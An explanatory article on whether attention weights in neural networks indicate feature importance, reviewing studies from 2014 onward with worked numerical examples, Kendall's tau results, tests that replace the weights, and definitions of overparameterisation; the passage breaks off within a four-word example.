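# Attention weights as a measure of feature importance, and their connection to overparameterisation

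## What attention weights, feature importance and overparameterisation are

Attention is a component of neural networks that combines a set of vectors, one for each piece of the input, into a weighted average. In a network for text, the pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network computes new weights for each input, and these are never negative and sum to one. Each weight belongs to a position in the text, so readers can easily shade the words by weight and interpret the darkest as those that mattered most to the output. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether this interpretation is right.

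A network is overparameterised if it has more trainable parameters than it needs to fit its training data, so that many different parameter settings fit the data equally well. Some of these settings may give different attention weights for the same text, which makes it hard to give the weights a single meaning. But the extra parameters can also help, because in some mathematical proofs they are what allows training to find the predictive tokens.

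### From a plain average to attention

A classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative has to cope with reviews of any length, but its last step needs a fixed number of inputs. The simplest remedy is to turn each of the $T$ tokens into a vector $v_i$ and take the plain average, $c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i v_i$. Every token then has the same share, $1/T$, and "the" counts for as much as "dreadful". Attention replaces the fixed share with one that depends on the text:

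1. A trained function gives each position a score $e_i$. In the most common version $e_i = q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}$, where the "key" $k_i$ is a vector computed from token $i$, the "query" $q$ is a vector standing for whatever the average is needed for (a question about the text, say), and $d$ is the length of both.
2. The softmax function turns the scores into weights: $\alpha_i = \exp(e_i)/\sum_j \exp(e_j)$.
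3. The layer averages the value vectors with those weights: $c = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$.
4. An output step turns $c$ into a prediction, for instance by taking $\theta \cdot c$ with a trained vector $\theta$ and squashing the result into a probability.

When all the scores are equal, the result is the plain average. Adding the same number to every score does not change the weights, so a weight is a relative share, not an absolute amount. A weight of 0.1 is small among three tokens but very large among a thousand. Training adjusts $\theta$ and the functions that produce the queries, keys and values, but it does not store the weights $\alpha_i$.

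Take a three-word review, "moving, brilliant, overlong", with each word as one token, value vectors of two numbers each, and $\theta = (1, 1)$. (The numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic short.)

| Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value vector | $\theta \cdot v_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moving | 1.79 | 6 | 0.6 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| brilliant | 1.10 | 3 | 0.3 | (1, 2) | 3 |
| overlong | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | (0, −1) | −1 |

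The weighted average is $0.6\,(2,0) + 0.3\,(1,2) + 0.1\,(0,-1) = (1.5,\ 0.5)$. Its two entries add to an output score of 2.0, which the logistic function converts into a probability of 0.88 that the review is positive. The three tokens contribute $1.2$, $0.9$ and $-0.1$ to that score. A heatmap of the attention weights would show "moving" darkest and "brilliant" at half its strength.

### One pooling layer, or hundreds of heads

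The layer in this example pools a text. It runs once, just before the output step, and produces one set of weights, so a 100-token review gets 100 weights. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks of this kind, in which an encoder converts the tokens into vectors and a single attention layer then averages them for a classifier.

Self-attention, used in the Transformer architecture behind current language models, produces many more weights. Each position has its own query and its own average over the positions, so a 100-token text gives a grid of 100 by 100 weights. In models that generate text, about half of the grid is zero because no position may draw on later ones. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, and the model stacks many layers. With 12 layers of 12 heads, the same text produces 144 grids and 1.44 million weights.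 Anyone who wants one number per word has to choose a head and a layer, or devise a rule for combining them.

After the first layer, the vector at position 5 combines information from token 5 with an average over other positions. A large weight on position 5 in layer 8 is therefore a weight on that mixture rather than on token 5 alone. Pooling layers have the same problem when the encoder beneath them mixes the tokens, as it usually does.

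### Two measures of importance that can disagree

Feature importance is how much an input element affects the output when that element is changed in a specified way. The choice of change matters a lot, as the two standard measures show.

One measure is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a token's representation changes slightly. Jain and Wallace represent a token as a 1 in that word's slot and a 0 in every other slot of the vocabulary. They take the absolute value of the derivative of the output with respect to the 1, holding the attention weights fixed. In the three-word review, where no encoder mixes the words, raising the 1 for "moving" to 1.01 lengthens its value vector by one per cent and adds 0.012 to the output score. The gradient is therefore $\alpha_i\,|\theta \cdot v_i|$, which is 1.2 for "moving", 0.9 for "brilliant" and 0.1 for "overlong". Measuring the probability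 instead of the score multiplies all three by the same factor. The gradients rank the words in the same order as the attention weights.

The other measure, leave-one-out, is the change in the output when we delete a token and run the model again. Without "moving", the exponentials 3 and 1 remain, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and the output score is $0.75 \times 3 - 0.25 \times 1 = 2.0$, the same as before. Without "brilliant" the score falls to 1.57, and without "overlong" it rises to 2.33. So "moving" has a leave-one-out importance of zero, despite having 60 per cent of the attention and the largest gradient. "Overlong" is more important by this measure, with only 10 per cent of the attention.

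The reason is visible in the algebra. If $s$ is the output score for the whole text, deleting token $i$ lowers it by

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(\theta \cdot v_i - s).$$

Deleting a token changes a text's score only to the extent that the token's contribution per unit of weight differs from that score. "Moving" contributes 2 per unit of weight and the review's score is 2, so the score stays the same when "moving" is deleted and the other words take over its weight. Similarly, if a review contains ten words of praise, deleting any one of them may barely change the score, even though together they determine the prediction.

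Both measures are valid, but they describe different changes to the input. The gradient measures the effect of slightly strengthening a word while the attention weights stay fixed, and leave-one-out measures the effect of removing the word entirely. Both have known defects in real networks. Holding the weights fixed leaves out the effect a word has by shifting attention elsewhere, while deleting a word alters the encoded vectors of its neighbours and may leave a sentence unlike anything in the training data. Jain and Wallace consider both measures insufficient for interpreting a network, but use them because their meaning is at least clear, which seems reasonable. A finding that attention does or doesn't track importance is therefore incomplete unless the researchers specify which change to the input they mean.

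### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. They worry about a judge who receives a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasoning the model did not use, and a less convincing explanation would have done less harm.

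Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the model when the heatmap looks sensible, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's computation. Some researchers had called attention "inherently interpretable", which they treat as a claim that needs testing.

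They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs. The three-word review supports this graded view, because its attention weights agree with one reasonable measure of importance and disagree badly with another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still uses the same two terms and adds utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people reach their goal. It also still lists attention weights as a method for scoring tokens, along with deletion and gradients.

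### Overparameterisation, and two things that resemble it

In the standard sense, a model is overparameterised when it has more parameters than training data points. Suppose a model predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and the only training example has inputs (1, 2) and target 4. Then $w_1 = 4, w_2 = 0$ fits perfectly, and so does $w_1 = 0, w_2 = 2$ or any other point on the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 4$. Which of these the model ends up with depends on the training procedure. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) states more generally that with many more weights and biases than data points, there are generally infinitely many parameter settings that reproduce the data exactly. These settings form a surface whose dimension is the number of parameters minus the number of data points, a result that *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) credits to Cooper.

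For networks with several outputs, Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, set the threshold for overparameterisation at the number of outputs times the number of examples, because the network has to match each output on each example. A common example is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. With ten outputs per image, a network has 600,000 numbers to match. According to *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019), the best networks on CIFAR-10 all had at least 1.5 million parameters, so they were overparameterised whether the threshold is the number of images or the number of outputs times images.

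Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?* (Duzgun, Jelassi and Li, 2024) first describes overparameterisation as having "more parameters than necessary to fit the training data" and notes that many works compare the number of parameters with the number of data points. For its experiments, however, the paper defines the term by width, calling the full-width network overparameterised and narrower copies of it underparameterised, regardless of the number of examples. The full-width networks, including a small Transformer with four layers and four heads, are also overparameterised by the usual comparison of parameters with data points.

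Despite their size, large language models are mostly not overparameterised by this measure during pretraining, because every token of the training text is something to predict and there are far more tokens than parameters. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) cites 15 trillion tokens for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 6 trillion for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, or roughly 1,900 and 860 tokens per parameter. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected the figures for 257 base models. Among those that use all their parameters for each token, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models below one billion parameters, 1,040 for those between one and ten billion, and 210 for those between ten and a hundred billion.

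But parameters outnumber training examples when someone adjusts such a model on a few thousand labelled examples, or trains a classifier from scratch on a small collection. The smallest data set in Jain and Wallace's study has 1,426 training texts and a vocabulary of 8,853 words, so if training adjusts the word vectors, they alone contain more parameters than there are texts.

People often confuse two other kinds of surplus with this one. The first is a surplus of attention weights over output dimensions. For a text of $T$ tokens, a head computes $T$ weights but outputs only the averaged vector, which has $d$ numbers. In the three-word review, the two output numbers and the rule that the weights sum to one give three equations for three unknown weights, just enough to determine them. A fourth word would add an unknown but no equation, so the weights could shift without changing the output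 (the set of such shifts is called a null space). This surplus grows with the length of the text and does not involve training data. A tiny model trained on a vast corpus has it whenever the text is long enough, while a heavily overparameterised model whose heads output 64 numbers need not have it on a ten-word sentence.

A layer may also have more attention heads than its task needs, such as sixteen where four would be enough. The number needed depends on the task, and researchers find it by removing heads and measuring how much performance drops. A surplus cannot be inferred from the parameter count, because the usual design divides a fixed width among the heads, so eight heads of 64 dimensions and sixteen heads of 32 have the same number of parameters.

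Strictly speaking, overparameterisation means only having more parameters than training data. The other two also let several attention patterns work equally well, which is presumably why people confuse the three, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### Heatmaps as explanations, 2014 to 2018

Attention was introduced to help neural networks translate long sentences. Earlier networks encoded a whole sentence as one vector of fixed length, and quality dropped as sentences got longer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced a network that computes a new weighted average of the vectors for the source words each time it produces a word. For English to French, with training sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

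Bahdanau and colleagues also plotted the weights for four sentences and read the plots as showing which source positions "were considered more important" for each translated word. For "European Economic Area" the weights run backwards, as French word order requires. For the "l'" of "l'homme" they fall on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the French article depends on the noun. But this reading of the weights rested on only those four plots, whereas the translation performance of attention was tested on 3,003 sentences. Each source vector also contains information about the entire sentence, with a focus on the words nearby, as Bahdanau and colleagues state, so a weight on the position of "Area" is not a weight on that word alone.

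Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, applied the method to image captions. For each word of the caption, their network takes a weighted average of 196 vectors from a 14-by-14 grid over the picture, and they describe each weight as the relative importance of its location in that average. When the weights are enlarged, blurred and laid over the photograph, they form a bright patch that moves from object to object as the caption proceeds. Xu and colleagues present this as an extra layer of interpretability and report that the patches "correspond very strongly with human intuition", even when the caption is wrong. In those cases, the patch suggests what the network mistook for the thing it named.

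That is a judgement of plausibility, because they did not cover up the bright patch to see whether the word changed. Two details of their set-up also call for some caution. Neighbouring grid cells draw on heavily overlapping parts of the image, and a penalty in training pushed the network to spread its attention evenly over the picture in the course of a caption, so the weights partly reflect that penalty.

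Reading attention weights as importance had higher stakes in medicine. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) predicted heart failure from patients' visit records, using a network designed to be interpretable. Choi and colleagues noted that in ordinary attention models, a recurrent network blends earlier visits into each vector before the averaging, which hinders interpretation. They therefore used recurrent networks only to compute the weights, and kept each visit's vector a simple sum over the medical codes from that visit. The model was about as accurate as a plain recurrent network (an area under the curve of 0.8705, against 0.8706).

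Choi and colleagues find the influential visits by taking the largest attention weights, which they call straightforward. To find how much a single diagnosis contributes, they multiply the visit's weight by a second set of weights and by the output coefficients, so a visit with a large weight can still contribute almost nothing if the other factors are small. They demonstrate the method on one patient, whose old skin complaints contribute little and whose recent heart problems contribute a lot. They also reversed the order of the visits, which cut the predicted risk from 24.7 to 9.0 per cent. This shows that the prediction depends on order, but it doesn't show whether the weights rank the visits by their effect.

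Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) ran the most careful check of the period in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*. Their network assigns billing and diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries and computes separate attention weights for each of 8,922 codes. For 100 predicted codes, they extracted the four-word phrase with the most attention, plus five words on either side. They mixed these snippets with snippets from three other methods and asked a physician, who was not told which method produced each one, which snippets adequately explained the code.

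| Source of the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

Mullenbach and colleagues conclude that attention finds meaningful explanations, and as a statement about plausibility that holds up. The second row shows how little it says about faithfulness. That method looks for the phrase that best matches the official description of the code and never consults the network, so it cannot be reporting what the network did, and the physician liked its snippets about as well. (It had some help: Mullenbach and colleagues left out the cases, about 12 per cent, in which no phrase matched at all.)

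The same network has a surplus by some counts and not by others. It has 6.14 million parameters and 47,724 training summaries, or about 129 parameters per summary, so it is overparameterised relative to the number of examples. But each summary carries 8,922 yes-or-no labels, which makes about 426 million numbers to match, so it is far from overparameterised relative to the number of outputs. It also averages over 1,485 tokens in a typical summary to produce a vector of 50 numbers, so it has far more attention weights than the vector has numbers. The translation and captioning networks had no such surplus of attention weights. The translation network averaged over at most 50 words in a training sentence to produce a vector of 2,000 numbers, and the captioning network averaged over 196 image locations to produce a vector of 512.

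By then this reading was common. Jain and Wallace illustrate it with a quote from a 2016 paper by Li and colleagues, which says that "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models." They list the captioning paper and both medical papers among those that claimed attention is interpretable. They add that one of the two of them had made the same claim. All these claims depended on the assumption that the inputs with high attention weights are responsible for the output. As far as Jain and Wallace knew in 2019, nobody had formally evaluated that assumption.

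## 2019: Do attention weights agree with other measures of importance?

Jain and Wallace put the assumption to a simple test. If attention weights show which words were responsible for an output, then sorting the words of a text by weight should give much the same order as sorting them by gradient or by leave-one-out. (They also swapped the weights for different ones to see whether the prediction changed, which is a separate question.)

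They used twelve data sets. Seven are for two-way classification, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, or messages about baseball from messages about hockey. Four are for answering questions about a passage. The last, SNLI, is for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

Jain and Wallace varied the encoder beneath the attention layer. Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that carries information along the text in both directions, so the vector at each position can depend on every word. They compared it with an "average" encoder that transforms each word separately, so the vector at each position depends only on the word there.

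### Kendall's tau on twelve data sets

Jain and Wallace compared the rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of words in a text and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. In the three-word review, attention and the gradient order all three pairs of words the same way, so tau is 1. Leave-one-out ranks "brilliant" first, "overlong" second and "moving" last. This ranking matches attention on only one of the three pairs, so tau is −0.33.

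Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, because they think the reader of a heatmap wants to know how much the output would change if a word changed slightly and its attention weight stayed the same. They got similar results with leave-one-out, which lets the weights change.

The table gives the average tau between attention and each measure for some of the data sets, with a range where the classes differ.

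| Data set | BiLSTM, gradient | Average encoder, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Anemia (discharge summaries) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
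| bAbI 2 (questions needing two facts) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

A tau of 0.37 means that the two rankings agree on the order of just over two thirds of all pairs of words, compared with half by chance. For 20 Newsgroups they agree on 54 to 57 per cent, which is barely better than chance. The correlation is statistically significant for nearly every IMDB review, but mostly because the reviews are long. The average review has 179 words, which form about 16,000 pairs, so even a weak correlation is significant.

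Jain and Wallace did not vary the number of parameters, so we cannot tell from these results whether surplus capacity causes the disagreement. Tau also shows no clear relationship with the amount of training data. 20 Newsgroups is the smallest data set and has the lowest tau, but tau is near 0.4 for both SST, with 6,355 training sentences, and SNLI, with about 549,000 pairs. CNN has 380,298 training questions and a tau of only 0.20.

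### Why mixing breaks the link between weight and word

The difference between the two encoders is the most informative part of the study, and some algebra explains it. With the average encoder, as in the three-word review, the attention weight is a factor in the gradient, so a fairly high tau is partly built in. With an encoder that mixes words, word $i$ affects the vectors $h_j$ at all positions, and the gradient becomes

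$$\Big|\sum_j \alpha_j\,\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\Big|,$$

where $x_i$ is the 1 that represents the word. The weight on the word's own position is now just one term among many.

Suppose an encoder blends the vectors of the three-word review, so that each position holds half of its own word and a quarter of each of the others. The attention weights stay at 0.6 for "moving", 0.3 for "brilliant" and 0.1 for "overlong". "Moving" now enters the average through its own position ($0.6 \times 0.5$) and through the other two ($0.3 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 0.25$), for a total share of 0.40. "Brilliant" gets 0.325 and "overlong" 0.275. Multiplying these shares by what each word contributes per unit of weight (2, 3 and −1) gives gradients with magnitudes of 0.80, 0.98 and 0.28. "Brilliant" is now the most important word by gradient, but a heatmap of the attention weights would still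 show "moving" twice as strongly as "brilliant", and tau has dropped from 1 to 0.33. Jain and Wallace suspect that this kind of mixing causes the BiLSTM's low correlations.

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) measured how alike the vectors become by averaging the cosine similarity between each position's vector and the mean of all of them. This average is 1 if every vector points the same way. For ordinary LSTM encoders it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across the paper's data sets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors in random directions. If all the vectors were the same, any set of weights would produce the same average, so the weights would mean nothing. But similarity does not fully predict how well attention tracks gradients. 20 Newsgroups and the tweets about drug side effects both score 0.77, yet in Jain and Wallace's networks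 attention tracks gradients much better on the tweets (0.45).

They then added a penalty for similar vectors to the training objective. This intervention provides stronger evidence than a comparison of encoders. Similarity fell by 71 to 93 per cent, while accuracy mostly held up. Agreement between attention and gradients improved on 13 of 14 data sets, all but SNLI. The networks also attended less to punctuation. On Yelp reviews, punctuation makes up 11 per cent of the tokens but received 28.6 per cent of the attention in the ordinary network and 3.1 per cent in the modified one.

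Attention can disagree with other measures even when no encoder mixes information between words. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives formulas for a one-layer network whose attention layer receives the word vectors directly. In this network, attention gives different explanations from gradients and from LIME, a method that masks words at random and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. In the paper's example, every method marks "questionable" as important to a sentiment prediction, but attention ranks "popular" above it. Attention weights also cannot show that "questionable" pushed the prediction towards negative sentiment, because they are never negative.

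### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They asked whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of what information those vectors contain from other words. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to one and reran only the final classification step. Unlike leave-one-out, this leaves the encoded vectors unchanged.

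Serrano and Smith trained 24 networks on four large collections: Yahoo questions sorted into ten topics, and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp sorted by rating. Half of the networks attend to all the words at once. The other half pool words into sentences and then sentences into a document, and Serrano and Smith tested only the last step in these. Each network had a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder (which mixes each word only with its near neighbours) or no encoder.

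In one experiment, Serrano and Smith compared the effect of removing the item with the largest attention weight with that of removing a random item. Removing the top item nearly always changed the output probabilities more, and the exceptions were mostly cases where the two weights were nearly equal. This supports using attention weights to measure importance, but the effects were often almost equal even when the weights differed by 0.4. In the recurrent sentence-level networks, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84 to 90 per cent of the test documents. Serrano and Smith find this surprising for documents that typically have ten sentences or fewer, though they point out that several sentences may each be enough to identify a topic.

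So they kept removing items until the predicted class changed, trying four orders: by attention weight, at random, by gradient, and by gradient times weight. The gradient is how fast the predicted class's probability rises with an item's attention weight. If the weights rank importance well, removing items by weight should change the predicted class after only a few.

The attention order usually needed fewer removals to change a decision than the random order, but more than either order that used gradients. In 10 of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order. When a recurrent network attended directly to words, the decision often stayed the same after a large fraction of them had been removed, whichever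 order Serrano and Smith used. Decisions changed sooner with convolutional encoders and much sooner with no encoder, which fits the idea that recurrent encoders spread the evidence over many positions.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to attention. A heavily weighted sentence may support the predicted class or oppose it, and removing one that opposes it only makes the decision less likely to change. The gradient has a sign, so removing sentences from highest gradient to lowest removes the supporting ones first. Serrano and Smith acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that attention might instead identify what pushes towards any class. But the gradient order had the same advantage in the networks without an encoder, where attention did about as well or better, so the sign probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

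Serrano and Smith's appendix includes one result more favorable to attention. In 14 of the 24 networks, removing the single item with the most attention changed the decision more often than removing the one with the highest gradient. Ranking by gradient still did better overall because it worked better on texts where several items had to be removed to change the decision. They conclude that attention "noisily predicts" the importance of the layer's inputs and is not a fail-safe indicator. This seems right to me as a summary of classifiers like these, and it is milder than the title of Jain and Wallace's paper.

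### Mutual information between vectors and outputs

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, reached a more favourable result by measuring mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each test text, they ranked the positions by attention weight. They then grouped the top-ranked vectors from all the texts together, did the same for the second-ranked vectors, and so on. After clustering similar vectors, they estimated how much information each group carries about the network's output. To check whether the groups with more attention also carry more information, they used a version of Kendall's tau that penalises errors near the top of the ranking more heavily.

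The average tau was 0.92 for a BiLSTM encoder with additive attention, which computes its scores with a small neural network. Across all encoders, it was 0.80 for additive attention but only 0.45 for dot-product attention, the kind that Transformers use. Wen and colleagues also retrained parts of the network separately. When they froze the vectors and retrained the attention layer from scratch, the correlation stayed the same or rose slightly. When they fixed the attention scores and trained everything else, the correlation fell on all eleven data sets, by between 0.07 and 1.70. This is decent evidence that additive attention learns to find informative vectors.

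Wen and colleagues' tau of 0.92 does not contradict Jain and Wallace's 0.37, because the two measure different things. Wen and colleagues rank groups of vectors gathered from a whole test set, so tau can be high even when the heatmap for a particular text is misleading. They also never change an input, and a vector can carry plenty of information about the output without affecting it. In a BiLSTM, many positions may hold copies of the same evidence. They acknowledge that their analysis covers only the encoded vectors, not the words.

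### Are gradients and rank correlation a fair standard?

Kendall's tau counts every pair of words equally, including pairs that hardly matter. In a text of 100 words, for example, ten might determine the prediction. Attention and the gradient might rank those ten in the same order and above the other 90, but each rank the 90 arbitrarily. Of the 4,950 pairs, the 945 that include at least one of the ten would then be in the same order under both measures, while the other 4,005 would cancel out on average. Tau would be about 0.19, even though the two measures agree on the ten words that matter.

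Jain and Wallace acknowledge that noise from irrelevant words may lower attention's correlation with other measures, but offer two replies. The same noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, yet that correlation is on average 0.2 to 0.25 higher than the correlation of either measure with BiLSTM attention. And attention's correlation with leave-one-out is about 0.375 higher with the average encoder than with the BiLSTM, which noise alone would not explain. These replies rule out noise that affects every measure and every network equally, but not noise specific to the small attention weights of a BiLSTM, whose order may be arbitrary even when gradients and leave-one-out rank the same words consistently. Jain and Wallace accept that attention might agree well with the other measures on the top few words, but say it is hard to decide how many words to count.

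Mohankumar and colleagues avoided this choice by using Pearson correlation, which compares the sizes of the scores and so depends mostly on the words with large ones. For ordinary LSTM networks, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.80 on IMDB and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups. Jain and Wallace had found a tau of about 0.1 on these datasets, but Mohankumar and colleagues trained their own networks, so the statistic may not explain the whole difference. The correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.80 on text classification, but were only 0.19 for detecting paraphrased questions and 0.16 for bAbI 2. The low taus therefore make the disagreement look larger than it is for single texts, but on some tasks that compare two texts, attention and gradients disagree under either statistic.

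The measures that attention was compared with are open to question too. Jain and Wallace say that gradients and leave-one-out are not "ground truth", and that how strongly attention should correlate with them is subjective. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular importance measures can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. These include Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and SHAP, which divides the output among the inputs by a rule from game theory. The theorem covers measures whose scores add up to the change in output. Plain gradients generally don't have this property, so the theorem does not directly undermine the 2019 study. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that rerunning the model on changed inputs can beat many complex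 measures once the user has a definite question, which is a point in favour of leave-one-out.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) disputed much of Jain and Wallace's work in *Attention is not not Explanation*. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports that they still accepted the correlation test as valid. The strongest challenge to that test came from repeating it on a Transformer.

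### The same test on Transformers

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, compared attention with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP. DeepLIFT scores inputs by comparing the network's activations with those for a reference input. They tested DistilBERT, a small Transformer, and a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's. They used attention rollout to combine DistilBERT's many grids of attention weights. This method traces each word through the layers using the weights alone.

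| Average Kendall's tau | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention with the other measures | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| The other measures with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |

(The second row leaves out pairs of closely related methods.) For the BiLSTM, the table supports Jain and Wallace's reply, because the other measures agree with one another much better than with attention. The reply does not hold for DistilBERT, where the other measures agree slightly better with attention than with one another. By the 2019 standard, nearly every method would count as a bad explanation of this Transformer, so a low score for attention is little evidence against attention in particular.

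In *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), the same researchers argue that people should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. They show a film review sentence for which almost all the methods highlight the word "technically", even though the average tau between them is 0.01. They also doubt that a single correct ranking exists, because if two words together make a contradiction, there may be no fact about which one matters more. These objections are convincing, but their proposed replacement is less so. Alongside other diagnostic tests, they suggest having people check whether explanations match human intuition, which would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

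Another way to test a Transformer is to trace each token's effect through the network. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) does this for OPT, a language model with about 125 million parameters. The method splits the model's final scores into a part from each earlier token, using linear approximations for the nonlinear steps. It measures a token's importance by subtracting that token's part and recording how far the log-probability of the next word falls. Attention weights, averaged over the heads in each layer, correlate only weakly with this measure. The correlation is highest in the first layer, before self-attention has mixed the tokens, which fits the explanation that mixing weakens the correlation.

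Gradients correlate somewhat better, but still weakly. One reason is that they shrink towards zero when the model is confident, so every token looks unimportant. This affects the OPT study, which pools tokens from many predictions, more than Jain and Wallace's two-way classifiers. In those classifiers, confidence scales all the gradients in a text by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. Tests that remove tokens from the input avoid the problem. In one such test, from *Contribution Weights* (2026), raw attention weights still predicted the damage less well than a score that accounts for the vectors being averaged.

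## 2019: Can different attention weights give the same prediction?

Jain and Wallace's second argument assumes that if a heatmap explains a prediction, a very different heatmap should give a different prediction. To test this without gradients or leave-one-out, they kept each trained network fixed, replaced only the attention weights for a text, and checked whether the output changed.

Jain and Wallace open with a scathing film review. The network gives it a probability of 0.01 of being positive, and the word "waste" appears largely responsible in the heatmap. They found other weights that emphasise "was" instead and still give an output of 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible. Even shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

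### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

The shuffling test runs the encoder once and keeps its vectors. It then assigns the same weights to random positions, reruns the output step, and repeats this 100 times for each text. Jain and Wallace measure the change in the output by the total variation distance between the old and new class probabilities:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)=\tfrac12\sum_c|\hat y_{1c}-\hat y_{2c}|.$$

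With two classes this is just the difference between the two probabilities, so a move from 0.88 to 0.80 is a distance of 0.08.

The other test is a deliberate search. For each text, an optimiser looks for "adversarial" weights that differ as much as possible from the original ones but move the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering, which has more possible answers). Jain and Wallace measure the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each set with their average $m$:

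$$\text{JSD}(\alpha,\beta)=\tfrac12\sum_i\alpha_i\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i\beta_i\ln\frac{\beta_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{\alpha_i+\beta_i}{2}.$$

It is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2$ or about 0.69, when no token has weight in both sets.

For a large share of the texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. One might expect this to be harder when a single word has most of the attention, but that tendency was weak. Shuffling also left the output nearly unchanged for many texts with one dominant weight. Chaszczewicz reproduces one of the simplest adversarial examples, in which a network reads that John travelled to the garden and Sandra travelled to the garden, and has to answer where Sandra is. The original weights emphasise Sandra's "garden" and the adversarial weights emphasise John's, with a change in output of 0.003. (This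 one is not very alarming, since it is the same word.)

The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. When the network had predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only weights similar to the originals. When it had predicted no diabetes, the search found very different weights. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words are near-conclusive evidence of diabetes, so the prediction changes sharply if those words lose their attention.

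### Why one output leaves so many weights free

For example, two different sets of attention weights can give the same output for a four-word review. As before, each word adds its weight times a fixed number to the output score.

| Token | Contribution per unit of weight | Original weights | Alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| gripping | 2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| superb | 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| film | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
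| slow | −2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The original weights give $1.4 + 0.2 + 0 - 0.2 = 1.4$, and the alternative weights give $0 + 1.4 + 0 + 0 = 1.4$. The probability is 0.80 either way, although the divergence between the two sets of weights is 0.43 and the second set gives "gripping" zero weight.

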